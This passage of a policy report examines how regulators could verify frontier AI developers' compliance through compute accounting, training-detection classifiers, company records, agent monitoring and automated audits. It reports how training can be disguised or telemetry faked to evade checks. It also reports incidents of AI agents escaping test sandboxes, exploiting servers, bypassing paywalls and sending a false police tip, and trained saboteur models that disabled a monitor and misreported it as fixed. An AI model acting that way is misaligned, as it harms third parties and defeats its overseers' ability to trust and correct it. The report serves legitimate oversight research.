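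The chip-hours should be accurate, but the provider may have to guess the utilisation. If it assumes 40% and the true figure is 20%, its estimate will be twice the real compute. If the true figure is 60%, the estimate will be a third too low. The bill also shows only the most compute the customer could have used for training. A customer with tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network was probably training a model, but it could have used some of them to answer users' questions.

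A developer could also split a run between providers to stay under a reporting threshold, as someone might split a bank deposit. If it divided the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four providers, each would see about 7.8 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. Staying below the EU threshold would take at least 32 providers, which seems far less practical. Splitting is therefore easier under a higher threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need a shared platform for combining each customer's records.

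Combining records requires knowing who the customers are. Under a know-your-customer rule, a cloud provider would have to find out who owns a company that rents a lot of compute and what the company plans to use it for. Banks already make similar checks to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order required a basic version for foreign customers training highly capable models, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

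The EU would have trouble imposing these duties alone because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, as at Google. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its provider to send data to the regulator as proof of compliance. This could help honest companies, but the regulator would presumably not receive data on dishonest ones, since they would not ask their providers to send it.

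#### Chips, electricity and satellite images

For developers that own their data centres, a regulator could begin with chip sales. Sellers could report large orders, and some buyers announce theirs, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could pass California's threshold in a little over eight days. Chip records therefore show which companies could do a large run, but not whether they did one. They also go out of date when an owner moves or resells chips.

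The 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The 100,000 chips in the example would be exactly at this threshold. A register of such clusters would give a regulator a list of places to check.

Electricity records can help show how heavily the chips were used. The EU already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which a regulator could convert into hours of chip use and compare with the declared compute. Erben and colleagues note that the energy data would have to be detailed enough. A monthly figure for a whole site would include cooling and every other job on the machines, so a regulator could not use it to isolate one training run.

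Satellite images are mainly useful for finding undeclared data centres. They can show a large building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the less robust supplements to its six main methods. Erben and colleagues would use this kind of surveillance only as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud, partly because it is intrusive. Neither study gives an error rate for finding AI data centres from images.

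### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Bills and electricity meters don't show whether a chip was training a model or running one (inference). Researchers have recently made progress in telling the two apart. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass followed by an update to the model's parameters. This extra work changes the chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic, so software can learn to recognise training without access to the model or its data.

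Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings NVIDIA chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 recordings of 162 kinds of work on nine types of chip, including ordinary training and inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation and video processing. The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training, so 10,000 non-training jobs would produce about 300 false alerts. Its accuracy was above 99% on each chip type missing from the classifier's training data.

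Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, using 20 families of disguise, and retraining it on the results. To measure how well it detected new kinds of disguise, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 92.2%. The classifier did worst on disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked, detecting only 43% to 87% of them when they were left out of its training.

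Those failures may matter less for frontier developers than they first appear to. Frontier models are always trained on many chips, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips together, because the chips have to exchange data in patterns that are difficult to hide. Their results suggest that larger runs are easier to detect, but they did not test this near frontier scale. Their largest machines had eight chips, and a frontier cluster can have more than 100,000.

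The problem is more serious when the developer controls the machine. The readings pass through software, so the developer could replace them with false numbers or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures are based on the assumption that this can't happen. Preventing it would require tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings. A cloud customer would find it harder to cheat because the provider controls the underlying system.

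One response is to avoid relying on the chip's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could still be informative when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. These measurements provide statistical signs that a chip is busy and are meant to supplement other evidence.

The newest experiment uses a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable sign of training was a brief dip in power during the parameter update.

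Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each time using a classifier trained on the other three disguises. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised that to at least 98%. This is encouraging, but they designed the rule to deal with that disguise, so the higher figure is little evidence of how well the rule would work against one they hadn't thought of.

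Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69%, depending on the model and the method. If the same slowdown applied to a large cluster, the 90-day run would take about four to ten months. A company racing to release a model might find that delay worse than complying with the law, though a government with a secret programme might accept it.

The sensor's readings are harder to fake than the chip's own, but someone has to install the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They tested a single chip, while a real cluster would have many chips and would need a way to protect every sensor from tampering.

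Baker and colleagues describe another external device, the network tap, which would intercept the data that chips send to each other. Software would then check this traffic against the work the operator had declared. In principle, a tap could reveal much more than a power sensor, including which computation the chips performed, but it could also expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis software as unfinished research, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those of the classifiers.

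### Making the totals balance

Recognising one training run doesn't rule out another. Compute accounting is meant to close this gap by establishing what all the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to add up the computing that the operator has declared and an inspector has verified, then subtract the total from what the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the operator can't have carried one out on those chips.

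The 100,000 chips in the example have 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose that in the next 90 days the company starts no declared training run, and its accounts read as follows:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 150 million |
| Research experiments | 40 million |
| Idle or under repair | 20 million |
| Unexplained | 6 million |
| Total available | 216 million |

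The unexplained part is less than 3% of the total. At 40% utilisation, it could supply about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just too little for a run above the EU threshold. At 60%, it could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is enough. A hidden run above California's threshold would need about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, far more than are unexplained, so the same accounts would rule it out. The EU's lower threshold is therefore harder to enforce by accounting, though it is also harder to evade by splitting a run between providers.

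The declared entries also need checking. If customers' requests took only 120 million of the chip-hours declared for them, the company could use the other 30 million to train a model and the accounts would still balance. An inspector could look for this by rerunning a sample of the declared work and measuring how long it takes. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on a small cluster that both sides trust, and using power meters or similar sensors to estimate the total work at the main site. They note that an operator might design code or data to mislead these partial reruns, and that tests to detect this still need to be developed.

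Even an honest company's reported computing power may not match what its chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated many calculations to save memory. Under the Commission's guidelines the smaller figure would be correct, since recomputation doesn't count. But a monitor comparing it with the chips' activity would find a third of the operations unexplained. A developer would need to report the legally required total and, separately, everything the chips did.

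A classifier has a similar difficulty with synthetic data. Chips that generate training data are running a model, so the classifier should label the work as inference. But the Commission counts this work towards training if the data isn't publicly accessible. To calculate the legal total correctly, a monitor would have to trace the data from the model that generated it to the model trained on it, which requires access to the company's internal records.

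### Compute that thresholds miss

Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more compute for each answer, such as by having it reason at length or produce several answers and choose the best. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a training threshold, because it often happens after the developer has handed the model over. A smaller model given enough compute per answer might therefore match a larger one that exceeds the threshold. Compute accounting would record these chip-hours but wouldn't show what the model could do with them.

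Research is even harder to track. Barnett (2025) examined the algorithmic innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of these innovations took less than the capacity of eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example could do that much computation in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

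Large clusters still matter to research. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale, so developers need larger tests to learn which are useful. A monitor would be more likely to notice those tests. But a regulator couldn't rely on compute records to enforce a ban on a research technique, because the early work would be lost among thousands of ordinary experiments.

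Secret data centres are a problem for every method that begins with a list of known chips. Scher considers them the hardest part of verifying an international halt to frontier research. They become harder to detect as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project then needs fewer human experts who might reveal it. The threat is somewhat different for a law such as California's, because a well-known company would have to hide the building, the chips and the power supply from its own suppliers and staff, and would risk legal action if anyone talked.

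### What works outside a laboratory

The least technical methods already work in ordinary business. Cloud providers meter customers' use of chips, and some offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, a task Scher compares to looking for prohibited experiments. The more precise methods have worked only in controlled tests.

| Method | What it can establish | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
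| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Providers already collect the data for billing |
| Chip sales and cluster registers | Who could carry out a large run | Some companies announce their purchases |
| Readings from the chip | Whether a chip is training a model | Tests by Rahman and Tajdari on machines with up to eight chips |
| External power sensor | The same, without relying on the owner's software | Tests by Gargiulo and Kulp on one chip |
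| Network taps | Whether chips are doing the declared work | A design that still needs research and suitable devices |
| Full compute accounting | Whether any large run is missing from the declarations | A proposal that depends on several unfinished methods |

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible, with a timescale of less than a year. That now looks optimistic, since Scher wrote in June 2026 that methods for verifying chip use still needed significant research and development. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers have built and attacked more of them. In the meantime, both studies give considerable weight to human sources, particularly whistleblowers and staff interviews, because these need no new technology.

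Much of this research addresses a harder problem than a state AI office faces. Baker and colleagues want methods that would work against a government determined to hide what it is doing. A state office mostly needs to find out whether a known company has omitted or understated a run, and less certainty may be enough for that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving auditors secure access to information about how a company allocates its compute. They say that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The highest level would rule out significant deception by the company.

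A regulator could still begin by comparing the chip-hours a provider bills each day with the training runs a developer declares. Erben and colleagues warn that logs from individual chips would be unwieldy, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest accepting averages instead. Software could handle far more detail than a human inspector. If a large block of billed chip-hours matched no declared run, the regulator would have reason to question the company, and the answer would have to come from the company's internal records.

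## Reading logs, code and internal records

Chip-hours that match no declared training run could have an innocent explanation, such as engineers repeating a failed experiment. The company's experiment records would probably show whether they do, since they list what each job was for, who started it and what it produced. Frontier developers keep many records like this for their own purposes, and a monitor could use them to check whether a company is meeting duties that nobody outside it can verify today.

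| Record | What it contains | A duty it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | Which model went live, where and when | A promise to test each model before internal deployment |
| Access log | Who or what used a model, its weights or a dataset | A promise to restrict access to the weights |
| Code changes | What changed in the software, who wrote it and who approved it | A promise to keep a safeguard switched on |
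| Experiment records | The purpose, settings, computing power and results of each run | Compute reporting, or a promise to run particular safety tests |
| Agent transcripts | What an AI agent read, wrote and did at each step | Incident reporting, and the accuracy of summaries of risks from internal use |
| Incident tickets | When staff noticed a problem and how they responded | Deadlines that run from discovery |
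| Decision minutes | Who approved a release or an exception, and on what evidence | A promise that senior staff will review risks before deployment |

The records are most useful together. For the model that went live on Tuesday and finished its tests on Thursday, the deployment log and test records establish the order of events. The code changes might show that on Monday night an engineer switched off the software that blocks untested models, and the minutes might show that a manager had approved this. The person deciding the case would then know that the sequence of dates wasn't a filing error.

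A regulator could ask for records when it wanted them. Scher lists this as one way to verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. The company would have to keep auditable records, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and give inspectors the parts they request. Scher thinks this would be easier for companies to accept than full-time auditors in their offices but would provide weaker evidence. Occasional requests also aren't continuous monitoring, and inspectors would see only what they thought to ask for.

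### More than people can read

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so human writing speed no longer limits how much code there is to check. AI agents also leave a transcript of each session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work.

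Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million. Its own model, Claude, then reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read even this reduced set.

Adding human reviewers at the end of an automated process doesn't always work either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring the company was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments are the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for success. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and problems arose faster than the reviewers could handle them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month while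 it rebuilt the system, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. A regulator could hardly order such a freeze whenever its inspectors fell behind.

### AI-assisted code review

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms ranks AI-assisted code review first among the 12 that apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors and accepted monitoring. Of the other 16, eight are meant to uncover secret projects, five check what known chips are doing, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal estimate of costs and benefits.

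In this design, an AI searches all of the organisation's production and research code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, for anything the ban might cover. Inspectors receive only the findings that bear on compliance, such as a notice that some code contains a novel training algorithm and is therefore prohibited research. The code stays private unless a finding calls for a person to review it more closely.

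An inspector could use the same procedure to check whether a company is following its safety framework. In the running example, the AI would look for any change to the deployment software that lets a model go live without a test record. It would give the inspector the change's reference number and identify the promise the change seemed to break. The company would then explain the change, and the inspector would ask to see the code only if the explanation was unconvincing.

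The monitor could catch this breach earlier by reviewing code than by reading the deployment log, because the engineer changed the code before the untested model went live. But code shows only what software can do. The engineer might have reversed the change before any model used it, and the monitor would need the log to find that out.

Much of the technology is already in use. Scher points to Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, AI tools that search code for bugs and security flaws, and suggests that developers could adapt some such tools to look for breaches. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

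One of Anthropic's mistakes suggests what an AI checking compliance might look for. The company tries hard not to train models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. Nobody had decided to break the rule, so meeting minutes and interviews would not have revealed the problem. An AI that knew the rule could have checked the settings for conflicts before each run, though it might have missed them too.

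Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters, perhaps only for runs above a certain size. This would work well with compute reporting, because each large run a developer declared would come with its code. Inspectors would also have far fewer such runs to review than ordinary code changes.

### Inference monitoring

Inference monitoring examines how people and agents use a finished model. Classifiers scan prompts, outputs and the use of tools such as a web browser. In Scher's scheme, they look for signs of prohibited research. As with code review, the material would stay private by default, and a person would review it only when something needed a closer look.

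Many AI companies already run classifiers on their own services to detect prohibited uses. Scher therefore expects that they could easily add AI research to those uses, but would find it very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything.

The state laws don't ban research, so inference monitoring would mainly help regulators find incidents that a company should have reported or included in its summaries of internal risk. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI agents involved in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their written reasoning and logs. That evidence is useful only if the agents cannot alter it, so Rein wants companies to protect their recording systems as critical security infrastructure.

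Scher concludes that automated methods such as these two would be the best way to monitor declared organisations. Inspectors know where these organisations are and can require them to submit their records. Inspectors would have no records to scan from a secret project, so Scher would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find one. The conclusion applies fairly well to California and New York, where the large developers are well known. However, it is based on Scher's judgment, not on a trial of any of the options.

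Scher identifies two difficulties with AI-assisted code review. Outside inspectors have to verify that the right review happens every time it should. They also need to know that the reviewing AI is skilled enough, resists manipulation and doesn't try to sabotage the process. Both difficulties also apply to inference monitoring, and the companies' experience with their own agents provides some evidence on each.

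### What the companies' monitors have found

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. It also caught every case that employees had reported.

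These results suggest that the workload is manageable, since 1,000 alerts in five months is about seven a day. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because employees report only what they notice. Matching their reports is therefore a fairly easy test, and the figures would omit any misconduct that both the staff and the monitor missed.

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. By October, the evaluation group METR had estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of what internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different traffic and OpenAI had adopted newer models in between. But a regulator who had relied on the March figure could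 have missed a gap of 6% to 25% in the traffic from the strongest models. The gap is an example of Scher's first difficulty, and it was measured by outsiders who had deep access to OpenAI's systems and needed it to do so.

Resolving a case after an alert can also take time. In one incident that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitor took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

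When Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its evaluations, it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure of its own, according to a letter from members of Congress on Rep. Casar's website.

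That first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant ones so it could disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. It then ran the search of 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

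The missed transcripts are a clear example of Scher's second difficulty. The larger search is reassuring, but Anthropic ran it itself, and a Claude model did the close reading. The earlier delay occurred because Anthropic had generally run automated reviews of evaluations only after the fact, and on only a sample of transcripts. It has since added a real-time classifier to its internal evaluations that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person.

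#### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, this time on real websites. Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when a model couldn't complete its task, it found a way around the obstacle instead of stopping.

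The best-known case took place on July 18. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model used the police tip form to say it might have information. The website marked the message as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

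Better reading of transcripts might not have caught this. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions could reasonably have found no breach. To flag this, it would have needed a broader rule, such as one against giving false information to real people.

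Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This sensible precaution implies that the company did not yet trust monitoring alone.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that incident-reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. If the January incident had been reportable, a deadline running from discovery would not have started until August. A company that reads its transcripts slowly therefore gets more time to report. Legislators could remove this advantage by also requiring companies to scan transcripts within a fixed period, such as a week.

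### What outside reviewers could see

Companies have begun to let outsiders assess their monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since reviewed parts of the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR's access differed considerably between reviews.

The first review came out on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They trusted the company's safeguards and training less, and they were not confident that its methods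 would have revealed a higher risk.

The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they assessed the company's description of its monitoring, not the underlying transcripts or alerts. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version still led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

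METR had much better access for the second review, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in place on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Regulators would want to know this about any company whose safety framework ties extra precautions to such a threshold.

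Access widened further in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is the closest existing arrangement to outside monitoring of a developer's internal records, but it depends on the company's consent, and six people can read only a tiny share of the material themselves.

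### Monitoring the models and monitoring the company

The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly look for misconduct by AI agents. A compliance monitor has to look for misconduct or mistakes by the company, such as skipping a required test or leaving a safeguard switched off. These may not appear in any agent's transcript.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of the second kind. Anthropic had let contractors who were providing training feedback chat with its models without the filters that block dangerous biological information. The company later admitted that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

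The problem was on a platform the company had overlooked, so reading more transcripts from the monitored platforms would not have revealed it. A compliance monitor could instead use access logs to list every route by which people or software reach a model, then compare that list with a list of the routes that have the required filter.

The same platforms had a second problem that such a list might have missed. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which also lacked filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. A monitor might have detected that the key was being used for unfamiliar work.

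An outside monitor could also check how a company handles its own alerts. Anthropic acknowledges that its human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A monitor could check how long each alert waited, who closed it and what reason they gave, then give an inspector a sample of the dismissed alerts to judge again. This would require much less data than reading every transcript, and it would test whether people act on the warnings they receive.

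Alert records would also help with the difficult question of when a company discovered an incident. If a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour on March 3 and staff opened an incident ticket on April 20, the regulator could ask what happened in between. Under New York's standard of "reasonable belief", the company might have been late even if it reported the incident on the day it opened the ticket.

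### The privacy of users and staff

Scanning every prompt and output would expose the private conversations of a developer's customers, who might be asking about an illness or a divorce. Checking most of the duties in the table doesn't require this. A monitor could check deployment times, test records and internal agents without reading anything customers wrote. Customer conversations would matter for checking some promises, such as blocking help with biological weapons, but the company could scan them with its own classifier and give outsiders only the results.

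A developer can limit what outsiders see through aggregation, which means reporting totals instead of individual records. For example, it might report that 400 models went live internally in one month and that three of them had no finished tests. This would reveal the breach without identifying the staff or exposing their work.

If the developer reported only that tests finished an average of five days before deployment, the report would not reveal the three untested models. Aggregate reports should therefore count exceptions. Even these reports can identify people in small groups, since everyone in the company may know which engineer was responsible for an untested model. An inspector would also need a way to open the individual records behind a suspicious number, because a missing test and a misnamed file could produce the same total.

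Staff would lose more privacy than customers under some proposals. One proposal in Scher's catalogue would have outside inspectors oversee monitoring software on the work devices of researchers at high-risk organisations. Many companies already use similar software to prevent data leaks and detect intrusions, so only the outside oversight would be new. Scher suggests that automated analysis could protect privacy by limiting what the inspectors see. A stricter version would require researchers to work in secure rooms without personal devices.

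The best argument for monitoring staff is that important decisions may never reach an official record. A manager can approve an exception in a chat message, and the deployment log will show only that the model went live. The finance industry has faced the same problem and responded by barring staff from discussing work on personal email or messaging services, so that supervisors can obtain the messages later.

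But monitoring everything employees type seems excessive for enforcing the current state laws. Companies could instead require staff to record each exception in the deployment system, and a monitor could raise an alert whenever a model went live with neither a test nor a recorded exception. General surveillance could expose whistleblowers, and it might also make the records worse, because employees who know that inspectors can read their messages may stop writing down their doubts. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, some of the mechanisms in his catalogue could enable political repression or suppress legitimate research.

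A less intrusive option is to ask several employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that the company is complying. Scher suggests at least five signatories, and notes that this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The statements would be most useful alongside automated checks, since an employee who had signed one would have a personal reason to object if the logs showed otherwise.

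Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, as Scher also observes. If agents take over more of the research, a growing share of the relevant records will be transcripts of their work, and inspectors may have less need to monitor employees' devices. The transcripts would still contain employees' instructions to the agents, so access to the transcripts would also need limits.

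## Automated audits of models and safety claims

Company records can show that staff tested a retrained model before using it, but not whether the model still behaves as the company says it does. To check that, someone has to test the model again. Developers may adjust internal models every day, which is too often for people to do all the testing themselves.

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help users break into other people's computers, and an outside auditor has tested one version and certified the claim. The developer then retrains the model on company code. An automated audit of the retrained version would have six steps:

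1. Select the safety claims that the change could affect. Retraining on code could easily affect this one.
2. Generate tests, such as 1,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks for help with a break-in.
3. Run the tests on the retrained model.
4. Grade each conversation according to whether the model helped.
5. Compare the results with those of the last certified version.
6. Report any difference to a person, along with the worst conversations.

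If the certified version helped in 4 of the 1,000 conversations and the retrained one in 19, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the retrained one helped in 7, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the software should run more tests before raising an alert.

### How Petri tests a model

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An AI model called the auditor then converses with the target (the model under test), playing the user and simulating any tools the situation needs, such as an email account. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores each conversation for traits such as deception and flags the most worrying conversations for people to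 read.

The first trial ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but its responses tended to include speculation about whether it was being tested, which made the comparison less certain.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 instructions. It warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which situations the researchers happened to include. This is less of a problem for monitoring, which mostly involves checking whether a new version is worse than the certified one. But the comparison is fair only if the same auditor and judge test both versions. Whenever someone upgraded the auditor, the software would have to retest the certified version too, so the developer would need to keep a copy of it.

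Anthropic already uses automated audits to compare model versions. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored better on its automated behavioural audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The same kind of audit showed what Anthropic called a "slight regression" in Claude Mythos 5.1. Since Anthropic published this unfavourable result, it is presumably not using the audit only for marketing, though it still chooses the tests.

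Petri is now in its third version, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

### How well auditing agents find hidden faults

Petri's auditor is one kind of auditing agent, an AI system that investigates another model. Researchers measure how well these agents work by training a fault into a model and checking whether the agents find it.

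In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for three auditing agents. The first had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review many of the conversations.

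These tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the agents seem to do better when they know what to look for. That should help with compliance monitoring, since a safety framework usually names the behaviour to test for, but the agents may be less good at finding faults that nobody has thought of.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

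The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than this one, although Anthropic had found such tools important in its 2025 experiment.

Giving the agent more evidence sometimes made it perform worse. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of Petri conversations. With the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often and used much of that questioning to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

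Haiku 4.5 is a small model, well behind today's best, so a current agent would probably score higher. The differences between target models may last longer. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group, whose models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, whose models had learned from examples and been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

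#### A test with saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed.

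A researcher who didn't know which of the five models was which had two hours to study the results of the automated audit. He identified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. But the agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, and its scores for individual conversations were nearly always right. That evidence was lost when the software averaged the scores across thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models misbehaved in minor ways. Five conversations out of 2,000 with the worst score of 1 raise the average by at most 0.0025. The researcher caught the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A monitor that sent a regulator only averages would have missed two of them.

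#### Consistency and reluctance

Continuous audits also have to give consistent results. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested consistency by giving eleven AI models each of 45 financial audit tasks eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 69% of attempts, but in all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. An agent that inconsistent could report a change in a model that hadn't changed. One remedy would be to audit the certified version several times first to learn how much the results vary.

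An AI auditor's safety training can also interfere with an audit. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a tool for testing AI agents that operate a computer through typed commands, using an auditor that plays a malicious user. The paper argues that existing auditors either refuse this role or play it badly, which makes the agent being tested look safer than it is.

### What a planted fault proves

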